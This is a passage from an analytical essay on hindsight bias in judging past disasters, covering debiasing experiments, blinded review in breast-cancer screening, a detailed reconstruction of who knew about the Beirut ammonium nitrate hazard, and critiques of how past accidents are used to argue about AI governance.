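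More generally, if someone's best estimate of a risk is *m*, and *s* is the standard deviation of the values they think it might have, the event should raise their estimate to

*m* + *s*²/*m*.

In Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment everybody knew the odds exactly, so *s* was zero and learning the result should not have changed anyone's judgment. Among the students who judged the Duluth drawbridge, the average estimate of the flood risk was about 9% without knowledge of the flood and 13% with it. By the formula, that increase is right for someone whose uncertainty about the risk had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which seems reasonable when the witnesses disagreed.

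However, the judge in the campsite case has so far learned only about the river. Suppose a surveyor who is right nine times in ten had told the council which kind of river it was, and the council won't reveal what the surveyor said. Before the flood, there was a 50% chance that the surveyor had warned of danger. The flood raises that chance to 83%, so the judge has good reason to suspect that the council was warned.

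If the council had no surveyor and no other way of finding out, it knew only what the judge knew at the start. The judge should assess its decision using a risk of 5.5%, even though 9.2% is now a better estimate.

Finally, suppose the surveyor's report turns up and describes the river as the safer kind. In that case, the council was entitled to put the risk at about 1.9%. The flood makes it slightly more likely than not that the surveyor was wrong, but the council couldn't have known that. As Sanchirico says, the outcome is only indirect evidence of what the defendant knew, and it adds nothing once we can find that out directly.

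This weakens Sanchirico's objection to the Duluth experiment. He suggests that the students might reasonably have assumed the city knew more about the danger than they did, because it had built and operated the bridge. Perhaps it did, but the students had already heard about the commission's memo and the river's history, so it is hard to see what else the city would have known that mattered much.

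Sanchirico also proposes an experiment to separate the rational shift from the bias. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one group a ball drawn from it, and puts the ball back. Both groups then see a red ball drawn from the same urn. The group that missed the first draw should now put the chance that it was red at 62.5%, up from 50%, and any further increase would be bias. Hedden accepts that people may overshoot, but he worries that trying to remove hindsight bias could make juries less accurate.

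An outcome can therefore be evidence that a hazard was serious and that the people in charge knew about it. It can't show whether a precaution was worth its cost at a given level of risk because, as Wittlin argues, that is a matter of judgment, not fact.

### People who saw it coming

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins argue that many disasters surprise organisations that already had all the information they needed to expect them. Typically the leaders know that a problem exists and is getting worse. But fixing it would cost money now to prevent a disaster that might not happen anyway, and a small group that profits from the status quo lobbies against change. The book's main examples are the weakness of American airline security before September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

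These features explain well why people put off precautions, but many problems that never end in disaster share them, including much overdue maintenance. Bazerman and Watkins, like Turner, chose their main examples after the disasters had happened, so we can't tell whether the features predict disaster.

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, the former counterterrorism coordinator, and R. P. Eddy try to work out whom to believe. They consider the warning, the person giving it, the people who must act and the critics. The credible warners they describe are proven experts who argue from data, feel personally responsible for raising the alarm, and are often anxious and hard to get along with. They also think people tend to wrongly dismiss a warning when nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before, or when nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it.

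One of the best examples of an ignored warning comes from Yukinobu Okamura, a Japanese geologist. In 2009 he told a government panel reviewing the Fukushima nuclear plant that a tsunami in the year 869 had reached far inland, and objected that the review had not taken it into account. His warning was specific and backed by physical evidence, and he gave it two years before a tsunami wrecked the plant.

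But the book's historical cases are all about people who proved right. One of them, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, foresaw trouble at Citigroup in 2007. In 2010 she predicted a wave of large defaults by American cities and counties, which never came. She was presumably just as expert and confident the second time, so it would have been hard to use the criteria to tell her good warning from her bad one. Clarke also had a personal interest in the subject, because he felt the government had neglected warnings he gave before September 2001.

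The second half of *Warnings* is a fairer test because it covers people whose predictions had not yet come true, including those worried about pandemics, rising seas and artificial intelligence. Clarke and Eddy can't now drop anyone whose prediction fails. The pandemic warning looked right within three years, but most of the other predictions have no deadline, so it is hard to say when they would count as wrong.

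The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects to the opposite mistake, treating an accident as unavoidable when managers could have prevented it. Perrow had used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as his model of a normal accident. Hopkins replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures are enough to explain it. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo asking for clearer instructions to operators, but the company never sent them. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake.

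Hopkins is persuasive about that accident because the memo described the mistake and the remedy was a letter to customers. His case would be even stronger if he could show how many similar memos the company had received, though sending a letter about each one would have cost little.

### What would prove each claim

The charge that people ignored a known precaution contains four claims, and evidence from before the disaster can support each of them.

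| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-makers knew of the hazard | A specific written warning that reached the person who had to act | A memo in someone else's files, or a witness's later memory |
| A remedy was available and would have worked | A rule already in force, or similar operators who complied with it | A remedy devised afterwards, or one that would not have stopped this accident |
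| They could tell this warning from others | A count of similar warnings, or a limit set in advance that this hazard exceeded | The warning read on its own |
| The remedy was worth its cost | An estimate made at the time, covering every case that looked as serious | The price of one precaution set against the loss that occurred |

If similar operators took a precaution, that is particularly good evidence that it was practical. An organisation may have rules that nobody could follow in practice, but if nine out of ten ports follow a rule, the tenth can hardly call it impractical.

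### The Beirut explosion

On 4 August 2020 a fire at the port of Beirut set off a store of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser also used to make explosives. The explosion killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged 77,000 apartments. A ship had brought 2,750 tonnes of it there in November 2013, and port authorities had moved it into a warehouse, hangar 12, in October 2014.

Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) reconstructs what officials knew from more than 100 documents. The organisation wants governments to sanction officials it considers responsible, and it collected documents only about this hazard. But most of the documents date from before the explosion, so hindsight can't have affected their wording.

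#### Who knew

Officials at the port knew early. In February 2014 a customs colonel, Joseph Skaf, wrote that the cargo was explosive and threatened public safety, and proposed moving the ship away from the quay. In April lawyers acting for the ship's captain sent the transport ministry a 16-page list of earlier ammonium nitrate disasters. (They got some of the chemistry wrong, and a list of explosions can't tell anyone how many stores never exploded.)

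In October, Nehme Brax, a customs official at the port, wrote that the port lacked the special facilities the material needed. He wanted to hand the material to the army or send it abroad "to avoid any potential disaster resulting from the ignition of the material". He warned again in 2015, 2016 and 2018.

Much of this information did not reach senior officials. The transport official who received the lawyers' letter repeated its warnings in his reply to them, but when he wrote to the state's own legal representatives, he mainly described the danger of the ship sinking. In May 2020 an officer of State Security, an agency under the president's defence council, reported that a fire would cause "a huge explosion with catastrophic consequences on the port of Beirut". The agency left that sentence out of the report it sent to the president and prime minister on 20 July, which focused on the risk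 of theft. It did tell them that the material was highly explosive.

Accounts given after the explosion are less useful. Two officials spoke a year later, when both had reason to protect themselves. The prime minister, Hassan Diab, told Human Rights Watch that on 3 June 2020 his adviser had reported 2,700 kilograms of TNT at the port. The head of State Security, Tony Saliba, said he had personally told Diab that evening that there were 2,700 tonnes of ammonium nitrate and that it was explosive.

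#### What they could have done

The simplest precaution was to store the ammonium nitrate properly. British standards limit each stack to 300 tonnes. Australian standards allow 500 tonnes, but only if the nearest homes are at least 890 metres away. In Beirut the nearest inhabited building was 480 metres away, and the nitrate shared the hangar with fireworks, kerosene and detonating cord. Several countries forbid storing it near such materials. Data on how well foreign ports follow these rules would be even stronger evidence, but Human Rights Watch doesn't provide any.

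Lebanese law also restricted ammonium nitrate containing 33.5% nitrogen or more, and required the army to approve and inspect imports. In April 2014 a customs captain cited a document that put the limit at 34.5% and treated the cargo as exempt, although nobody had yet tested it. In February 2016 a test put the nitrogen at 34.7%, above both limits. Customs told the army, which replied that it did not need the material and suggested offering it to an explosives company or sending it back.

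Human Rights Watch thinks the army could have removed the 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, because soldiers removed and destroyed 4,350 kilograms of ammonium nitrate at the port after the explosion. But that is less than 0.2% of the full amount, so it is weak evidence that the army could have dealt with all of it. Its former commander said the army had nowhere to store the material and no way to destroy it.

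Selling or exporting the cargo was probably more practical. Customs directors asked judges for permission at least six times between 2014 and 2017. The judges sent the letters back, passed them on or said they had no jurisdiction, and the directors kept using the wrong procedure. All five judicial sources consulted by Human Rights Watch thought customs could remove the cargo without a judge's permission, though one was unsure whether customs first had to end the transport ministry's legal custody. The directors therefore didn't quite ignore the problem, since they knew about it and spent years writing letters, but those letters could not solve it.

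One precaution may have caused the disaster. In June 2020, after the warning about theft, the chief prosecutor ordered guards and repairs for hangar 12. Workers were welding its doors on the afternoon of the explosion, and sparks may have started the fire. Investigators had not settled the cause by mid-2021. Removing the nitrate would have prevented the explosion however the fire began.

#### Whether the warning stood out

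The president, Michel Aoun, defended himself by asking, "Do you know how many problems have been accumulating?" Diab said that the information in his security files was wrong three-quarters of the time. Both were arguing that the warning was hard to pick out among other problems and unreliable reports. The argument has some force for these two men, who received a three-page report two weeks before the explosion, in the middle of a pandemic.

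Officials at the port of Beirut can't argue that this warning was lost among thousands of others, because the nitrate sat in the same building for nearly six years and a test had found that it exceeded a legal limit. Human Rights Watch doesn't say how many other hazards looked as serious, but customs did try to deal with some of them. In 2018 the customs director sought money to clear expired medicines and chemicals from the port. The contractor for that work had inspected the site the year before, apparently without visiting hangar 12.

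#### Whether it was worth the cost

The evidence on cost is the thinnest. In March 2015 the transport ministry asked a college whether anyone could dispose of the nitrate and at what price, but Human Rights Watch reports no answer. The World Bank put the material damage at $3.8 billion or more, though officials could not have known that beforehand. Suppose they had expected an explosion to cause $500 million in damage and removal to cost $5 million. Removal would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an explosion, over the years the nitrate would otherwise have stayed, by more than one percentage point. With fireworks and fuel in the same building, it very likely would have. Officials also hoped to sell the nitrate, so removal might have cost much less.

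Moving the fireworks and fuel to another building would have been cheaper still. The general policy would have been affordable too, since it only meant keeping such materials apart wherever the port stored them.

For the port authorities, then, all four claims hold for keeping the fireworks and fuel away from the nitrate. They probably hold for removing the nitrate as well, at least from February 2016, but responsibility for that was spread over customs, the army and the transport ministry. (Human Rights Watch also asks whether somebody wanted the nitrate to stay in Beirut, in which case leaving it there was no oversight.)

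No court had tested this evidence by the end of July 2021. A judge had charged Diab and three former ministers with negligence, but the country's highest court then removed the judge from the case. His successor wanted to charge several former ministers with homicide with probable intent, which would require proving that each of them foresaw the deaths and accepted the risk, and memos written by other people could not prove that.

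The case against Aoun and Diab is weaker, since they could hardly have got 2,750 tonnes out of the port in two weeks. Diab had the report sent to two ministries, and one of them received it the day before the explosion. But either man could have had somebody warn the fire brigade. The firefighters who went to hangar 12 on the evening of the explosion didn't know what was inside.

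## Ways to judge past decisions without the outcome

Most of the Beirut memos were written before the explosion, but everyone who has judged them since knew about it. Warning the mock jurors in the Duluth experiment about hindsight bias did not reduce it. Researchers have also tried warning people earlier, having them consider other outcomes, and hiding the outcome. The evidence is strongest for hiding the outcome and weakest for the earlier warning.

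### Warning people earlier

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that warnings fail because jurors usually hear them after the facts of the case, when the bias has already set in. He gave 132 people online one of two short cases. In one, a student in a mask jumps out at his roommate with a fake gun, and the roommate's grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, a speaker at a political rally uses violent language, and the next day supporters who were there kill two congressmen. Before reading the case, half of the participants read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. They were also asked to read the facts as if they did not know the outcome.

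On average, people who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, and the others put it at 56.0%. The warning seemed to help in both cases, but the evidence was weaker for the rally, where chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%, though Conklin accepted 10%.

His overall result implies an effect of roughly d = 0.48, larger than the average hindsight effect of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found. This is a little suspicious, because the warning told people they were likely to guess too high, and some may simply have lowered their guesses by a few points. Nobody judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether 41.9% was about right or too low.

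Conklin also didn't try giving the same warning after the facts, so the timing may not have mattered. The judge in the Duluth experiment gave part of the warning at the start of the trial, and it had no visible benefit. Wording may matter more. Conklin cites a study of lawsuits against auditors in which a definition of hindsight bias had no effect on the verdicts, but a longer version helped. The longer version listed the kinds of things the auditors could not have known and called it "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use them.

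### Thinking of other outcomes

Psychologists more often recommend asking people how events could have gone differently. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff first tested this in 1977, as part of the experiment on scientific results that Chen and colleagues later repeated. When people who knew a study's result had to explain how it could have had the opposite one, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

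In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to give reasons for each of several possible diagnoses. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) lists their paper, *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, among the studies in which this method reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Sanna and colleagues suspected that the method could also increase hindsight bias, because someone who struggles to think of alternatives may conclude that there weren't any. They gave 79 students the passage about the Gurkha war. Students who did not know who won gave the side they were asked about a 48.3% chance on average, and students who knew gave the winner 58.2%. Others who knew the winner first had to list ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for two ways gave the winner 54.3%. Those asked for ten found the task harder, came up with 8.8 on average, and gave the winner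 68.0%.

The experiment is better evidence that the method can backfire than that it works. With about 20 students in each group, the four-point improvement from listing two alternatives is hard to distinguish from no improvement. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire when people had to list 12 alternatives for a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election. The backfire did not occur when people attributed their difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

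An investigator should probably write down only two or three other ways events could have gone. Difficulty finding them is sometimes informative. If an experienced signalling engineer can't think of any way two trains could have avoided colliding, perhaps there wasn't one. The alternatives need not be the opposite of what happened. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible second outcome made people's judgments less one-sided, though their participants explained hypothetical outcomes, not ones that had already occurred.

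Munnich and colleagues asked all 278 people in their two experiments to explain an alternative result, and found little hindsight bias. They think the exercise may have removed it. But they had no comparison group that skipped the exercise, so the bias might have been small without it.

Conklin's review reports mixed results for judges and mock jurors. Thinking of alternatives made no difference to practising state judges, but ranking the likelihood of several outcomes helped mock jurors. Roese and Vohs (2012) recommend considering alternative causes as well as outcomes, which would suit accident investigators, who often settle on one explanation early. They also worry that new ways of visualising data could strengthen the bias. Conklin cites a study in which a computer animation of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text with a diagram. An inquiry could easily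 withhold the animation until its members had judged the decisions.

### Hiding the outcome

A blinded review keeps reviewers from being swayed by the outcome. They see each file only up to the date of the decision, and cases that ended badly are mixed with cases that ended well. The best evidence on how much blinding matters comes from breast cancer screening.

When a woman develops symptoms of cancer after a clear screening result and before her next appointment, radiologists re-examine the old X-ray to see whether a colleague missed something. They face much the same problem as accident investigators, because a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a tumour appeared there.

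*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes a test with the X-rays of 59 women with interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. When three reviewers saw only these X-rays, they judged that 27%, 27% and 25% of the cancers had been missed. When the same X-rays were mixed with 416 others, nearly all from women without cancer, the figures fell to 15%, 15% and 12%. The reviewers also wanted to recall between 3% and 11% of the healthy women, so some of their correct choices may have been luck.

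Mixing the files may not be enough if reviewers know that they are taking part in a review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, put old X-rays into the daily work of three radiologists, never more than one a day, with the labels changed so that they looked current. Based on the radiologists' readings, 3 of 21 cancers counted as missed, compared with 6 of the 21 in an ordinary review, where radiologists knew that the pile contained missed or hidden cancers. The difference is only three X-rays and could well be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. About one X-ray in five in the ordinary review came from a woman who developed cancer, a much higher share than a radiologist sees on a normal day.

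The lower figures may not be the true ones, because a reviewer who knows where to look may notice a real sign that a careless colleague overlooked. But the colleague is accused of missing something a competent radiologist would have seen in ordinary work, and only a blinded review tests that. In Stockholm, reviewers at every unit picked out 4 of the 59 cancers under both methods, and the accusation of a mistake is most convincing in those cases.

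Reviewers can also record their judgments before they learn the outcome. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, a 2024 study, five radiologists scored 110 examinations blind. All five saw nothing suspicious in 53 of them, and the radiologists counted these as correct readings without looking again. They discussed the other 57 using the later images and laboratory findings. Knowing about the cancer could still bias that discussion, but it could not change the verdict on the 53 examinations that all five had passed. Since 2017, Britain has also had a separate category for signs "seen with hindsight", which *Interval cancers and duty of candour* calls "satisfactory with learning points". Accident inquiries could use a similar category, because an organisation can often learn from something that nobody deserves blame for missing.

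Courts have a rougher version of blinding called the split trial, in which jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injury. Conklin reports that defendants win more often in split trials but that studies disagree about whether the method reduces hindsight bias. Jurors can still guess that someone was hurt, because there would probably be no trial otherwise and the plaintiff may have to testify with visible signs of injury. Courts also don't give jurors a mix of cases that includes some where the same conduct did no harm.

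### Ten files from a cable-car company

Accident investigators could borrow the radiologists' method. Suppose a company runs cable cars at several resorts, and over twenty years its inspectors reported broken wires in 500 cables. Two of those cables later snapped and killed people, while the other 498 lasted until their normal replacement. Critics say the company ignored an obvious warning and should have replaced the two cables at once, for £200,000 each.

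A clerk who won't judge the cases takes the two disaster files and draws eight of the other 498 at random, because picking eight that look harmless would rig the result. The clerk removs names, places and everything dated after the manager's decision, puts the ten files into the same format and shuffles them. Five engineers from other companies read them separately. They know what a cable costs, but not how many of the files ended badly or that there has been an accident. For each file, they write down whether they would have replaced the cable at once and how likely they think it was to snap. The majority view counts as the panel's verdict. The clerk reveals the outcomes only after that.

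The most useful figure is *h*, the share of harmless files in which the panel would also have demanded a new cable. If the panel wanted new cables in 1 of the 8 harmless files, *h* is 12.5%. Applying the panel's standard to all 500 reports would have meant replacing about 498*h* cables that would have lasted anyway, plus any of the two dangerous cables it caught. The table shows three possible results, assuming that a new cable always prevents the disaster.

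| Panel wanted a new cable in | *h* | Cables replaced, of 500 | Cost per disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disaster files, 1 of 8 harmless files | 12.5% | 64 | £6.4 million |
| Both disaster files, 7 of 8 harmless files | 87.5% | 438 | £43.8 million |
| Neither disaster file, 1 of 8 harmless files | 12.5% | 62 | None prevented |

Suppose a disaster costs £20 million. The critics are right in the first row, because engineers who knew nothing about the accidents could tell the dangerous cables from most of the others, and replacing the cables they picked would have been worth the money. The warning in the third row looks obvious only because the cables snapped.

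In the second row, the panel's demands for new cables before both disasters are less damning than they may sound, because it demanded them nearly every time. Those two warnings did not stand out, and acting on every warning would have cost more than twice what it saved. But frequent warnings do not excuse the company if there was a cheap test, as there was with the ferries' oil samples. Scanning all 438 cables at £2,000 each would have cost £438,000 per disaster, plus the price of a new cable. The engineers' demands also can't replace the cost calculation, since the engineers aren't paying for the cables.

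Ten files are too few to support firm conclusions. A panel that picked three of the ten at random would include both disasters one time in 15. If the panel wants new cables in one of the eight harmless files, the true share among all 498 harmless files could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. With five out of 40, the range would narrow to between 4% and 27%. Adding files would help much more than adding engineers.

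The investigators could also give a second panel the same ten files with the outcomes included. If the second panel demanded new cables in both disaster files and the blinded panel in neither, the difference would show fairly directly how much hindsight had contributed to the accusation.

### Records made before the event

A blinded panel tries to recreate a judgment that people could have written down at the time. In *Hindsight Bias*, Yudkowsky argues that instructing juries doesn't help and that people have to record their predictions in advance. Fischhoff and Beyth could tell that their students misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips only because they had kept the originals. Records may not change how expected a result feels, since scientists who had preregistered their studies found their results no less expected than other scientists did, but they let other people check what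 was predicted. The case for keeping records rests mostly on logic, and there is little experimental evidence on how they affect accident inquiries.

A useful forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability. The pilots who called Reagan Airport "an accident waiting to happen" gave no date or probability. Even a forecast with all three is hard to judge by one event, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But if a company's engineers rate 100 unrelated hazards at 2% each for the coming year, about two should occur. If nine occur, the engineers were almost certainly too optimistic, because if their ratings were right, at least nine would occur in fewer than one year in a thousand. An investigator could conclude this without judging how obvious any of the nine looks now.

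Organisations can also decide in advance what will make them act. The cable-car company might promise to replace any cable with more than 5% of its wires broken. After an accident, an investigator could check whether the cable had exceeded the limit and how often managers had let other cables exceed it. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings was such a limit, and Mulloy's six waivers of it are much better evidence than anyone's memory of having been worried. Hindsight can still affect judgments about whether the limit was sensible.

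A hazard analysis records which accidents people thought possible. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of one method, STPA, which is based on Leveson's control model. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, map who controls what, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and then write scenarios in which that happens. After an accident, an investigator can check whether it matches one of the scenarios. If it doesn't, the analysts had not imagined it. If they listed it but did nothing, the investigator can ask why. Mylius found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method such as STPA, so an investigator of an accident at one of these companies might have little to compare it with.

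Matching an accident to a list of scenarios is impressive only if the list is fairly short or ranked, because analysts who write down 5,000 scenarios will have "predicted" most accidents. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google said that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but the people who made this judgment in hindsight knew which incidents to look for. It would be more convincing to seal the analysis, wait a few years, and count both the incidents it had listed and the listed scenarios that never happened.

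Managers may also record fewer concerns if they expect investigators to use the records against them. A company that records 500 concerns and acts on 400 leaves evidence of 100 that it did not act on, while a company that records none can claim that nobody knew. An inquiry should therefore not treat a lack of records as a sign of innocence.

### Where these methods stop working

If blinded review takes each engineer half a day per file, the five engineers would need 25 working days in total for ten files, and 105 for a set with 40 harmless ones. A public inquiry like Hidden's could spend that much time, but a hospital could not do so for every minor incident.

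Incomplete files are a harder problem. After a disaster, investigators collect thousands of pages about one decision, while a similar decision that turned out well may have left a single line in a log. A reviewer will easily guess which decision came before the disaster. The clerk can cut the long file down to match the short ones, but may then remove something the manager knew.

Even short summaries can reveal the outcome. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee* describes a trial of prostate cancer screening in which reviewers judged causes of death without being told which men belonged to the screening group. Minor details, such as the order of tests and treatments, gave them clues. After the researchers tightened the rules for writing the summaries, the share of cases in which reviewers couldn't tell a man's group rose from 33% to 45% for men in the screening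 group and from 30% to 48% for the others. Reviewers still thought they could guess the group in about half of the cases.

Investigators can hardly hide the outcome of a famous disaster from reviewers. Any engineer who reads about rubber seals and a launch on a freezing morning will recognise Challenger. Investigators could disguise the case as a decision about a pipeline, but the pressures and costs would differ from those of a shuttle launch. They could also give statisticians the temperature and damage figures without saying what the parts were, and ask for the risk at 31°F. That might produce a fair estimate of the danger, but it couldn't show whether Mulloy and Lund should have recognised it the night before the launch.

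## What past disasters are said to teach about AI

People who write about AI often use older disasters as evidence, and they mostly learn about those disasters from inquiries whose members knew the outcome. In the fullest recent example, Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Bhopal but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, and that AI companies are now repeating the pattern. They call it a misconception that such catastrophes were freak accidents nobody could have foreseen. They worry mainly about harm that AI already does, such as bias in medical software, and they reject talk of existential risk from future systems.

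### Six lessons

The table lists the lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned.

| Lesson | Past examples | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Three Mile Island, Challenger | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies see themselves as being in a race |
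| Managers don't want bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on tests of the model alone |
| Designers push responsibility onto users | Air France flight 447, Uber's self-driving car, Chernobyl | The "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Some of the evidence is good because it dates from before the disaster and can be recognised as a warning without hindsight. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

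Kroll and colleagues are most persuasive about precautions that don't depend on anyone spotting the right warning. In site reliability engineering, which large internet companies practise, managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up that time, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule this, but they then have to hold a review. The rule protects against faults that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone could have foreseen a particular one. But internet companies have plenty of small outages to learn from and lose money when their services are down, and nobody can set a budget that allows a few catastrophes a year.

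Their other success is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for checking the work that keeps submarine hulls watertight. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, also recommends it to AI developers. The essay reports that the Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. Kroll and colleagues count one loss, the USS Scorpion, which was never certified. It sank in 1968 after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to sea sooner. The record is impressive either way, but investigators never established for certain why the Scorpion sank, so we can't be sure the missing work would have saved it.

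### Known to whom?

Kroll and colleagues advise readers to assume that people made the best judgments they could with the information they had, but they never discuss hindsight bias itself. They also say, following Perrow, that failure is a "normal" behaviour of a system, and that designers who had foreseen it would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it.

If designers usually remove the dangers they foresee, most remaining accidents should be ones they didn't foresee. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon".

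Perhaps they mean that somebody in the organisation knew about the danger, even if the designers didn't. They write that "some" people across NASA's many teams and contractors knew of the risk to Challenger. Somebody often does know before a disaster, but "well-known" is a strong word for that. An organisation needs better communication when its knowledge is scattered, and better incentives when its managers ignore what they know.

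The paper lists Chernobyl under three different lessons. It says officials in a hurry ignored flaws in Soviet reactors, which would make the accident an adoption failure. It also says the accident depended on unforeseen interactions between parts that each worked as designed, which sounds more like a knowledge gap. Both can be true, but then only part of what went wrong was "well-known beforehand".

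One of their AI examples fits the claim even less well. Developers built software to find patients who needed extra care, and used each patient's past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had cost less than equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using costs would cause it.

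### One accident, several lessons

Other writers have drawn different lessons from the same accidents. Perrow and Hopkins had already disagreed about whether better management could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. Kroll and colleagues use it to show how knowledge about a plant's maintenance gets scattered. Barkett and colleagues argue that the operators had handled small faults informally until improvisation became normal practice.

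The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) argues that the accident shattered Americans' optimism about nuclear power, and that an AI disaster could do the same to their optimism about AI. CNAS therefore wants the government to keep its capacity to deal with major AI risks, but warns against heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats the accident as an example of successful learning, because the American nuclear regulator updated its rules afterwards.

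All of these lessons could be right. But if a writer can find support for so many lessons in one accident, the accident is weak evidence for any one of them.

Opponents of regulation also appeal to history. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World's Next Tech Revolution* argues that promising technologies nearly always provoke fears of doom, and that "in every historical case" the benefits far outweighed the harm. The second claim is hard to believe for asbestos or leaded petrol. The argument also has a selection problem, because nobody would be here to study the historical record if a technology had destroyed civilisation.

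Historical comparisons can still be useful for more modest purposes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some include the caveats that history happened only once, so nobody can observe the alternatives, and that the record may be biased. Hatz nonetheless thinks such comparisons provide useful concepts and warnings about failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite tight security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead.

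Ord needs only one case to show that tight security can fail. Kroll and colleagues make a claim about what disasters are usually like, which has to be supported by counting cases.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. They accept that these cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered. But the review was about that concept, so it presumably drew on studies by researchers who were looking for it.

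Kroll and colleagues are less careful about this. They warn that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely within the information technology sector". But these preconditions, like the dismissed complaints in Turner's inquiries, are a poor warning sign if most companies that never cause a catastrophe share them.

Hindsight can also affect how researchers classify the disasters in their sample. Suppose a researcher reads the inquiry reports on 20 disasters and classes 15 as adoption failures and five as knowledge gaps. A blinded panel, like the one for the cable cars, then checks the classifications. For five of the 15, the panel can't find a precaution that anybody had identified and could have used. That reduces the adoption failures from 15 to 10, or from 75% of the disasters to 50%.

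The panel should also check the other five, because an inquiry may have overlooked a precaution. If the panel reclassified one of them as preventable, the share would be 55%. Twenty disasters is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and the panel made no mistakes, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true share from about 27% to 73%.

Even if the 75% figure is correct, it doesn't show that organisations usually ignore precautions. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, each with a known precaution that always works. Organisations take the precaution in 950 cases and have no disasters, so none of these cases would appear in an inquiry report. They skip it in the other 50, and 15 of these end in disaster. Five more disasters come from hazards that nobody understood. Adoption failures then make up 75% of the 20 disasters, although organisations took the precaution 95% of the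 time. If the 950 hazards were as dangerous as the 50, about 285 of the precautions prevented a disaster and the other 665 turned out to be unnecessary.

Kroll and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that in any study of risk reduction "one tail of error cannot be observed", because an accident proves that something failed but a lack of accidents doesn't prove that anything worked. They don't apply the point to their own list of disasters. Records of near misses would help, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends them for working out how often a failure leads to harm. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, whereas AI in healthcare has nothing as standardised.

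#### Counting needless precautions

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, is an attempt to count the needless precautions that regulators had taken to protect health and the environment. It was written for a European Environment Agency series whose first volume contained only neglected warnings. The series editors had asked industry for examples of needless precautions and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four really were. One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976, a response that itself led to some deaths. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled.

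The result is striking because critics had chosen most of the cases to show that regulators overreact. But Hansen and Tickner's definition makes needless precautions hard to find. It counts a precaution as needless only if scientists are highly confident that the suspected danger didn't exist, and they rarely are. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A precaution against a real but tiny risk doesn't count as needless either, however much it cost. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count needless precautions but objected that the criteria were questionable and that many of the risks labelled "real" were highly uncertain.

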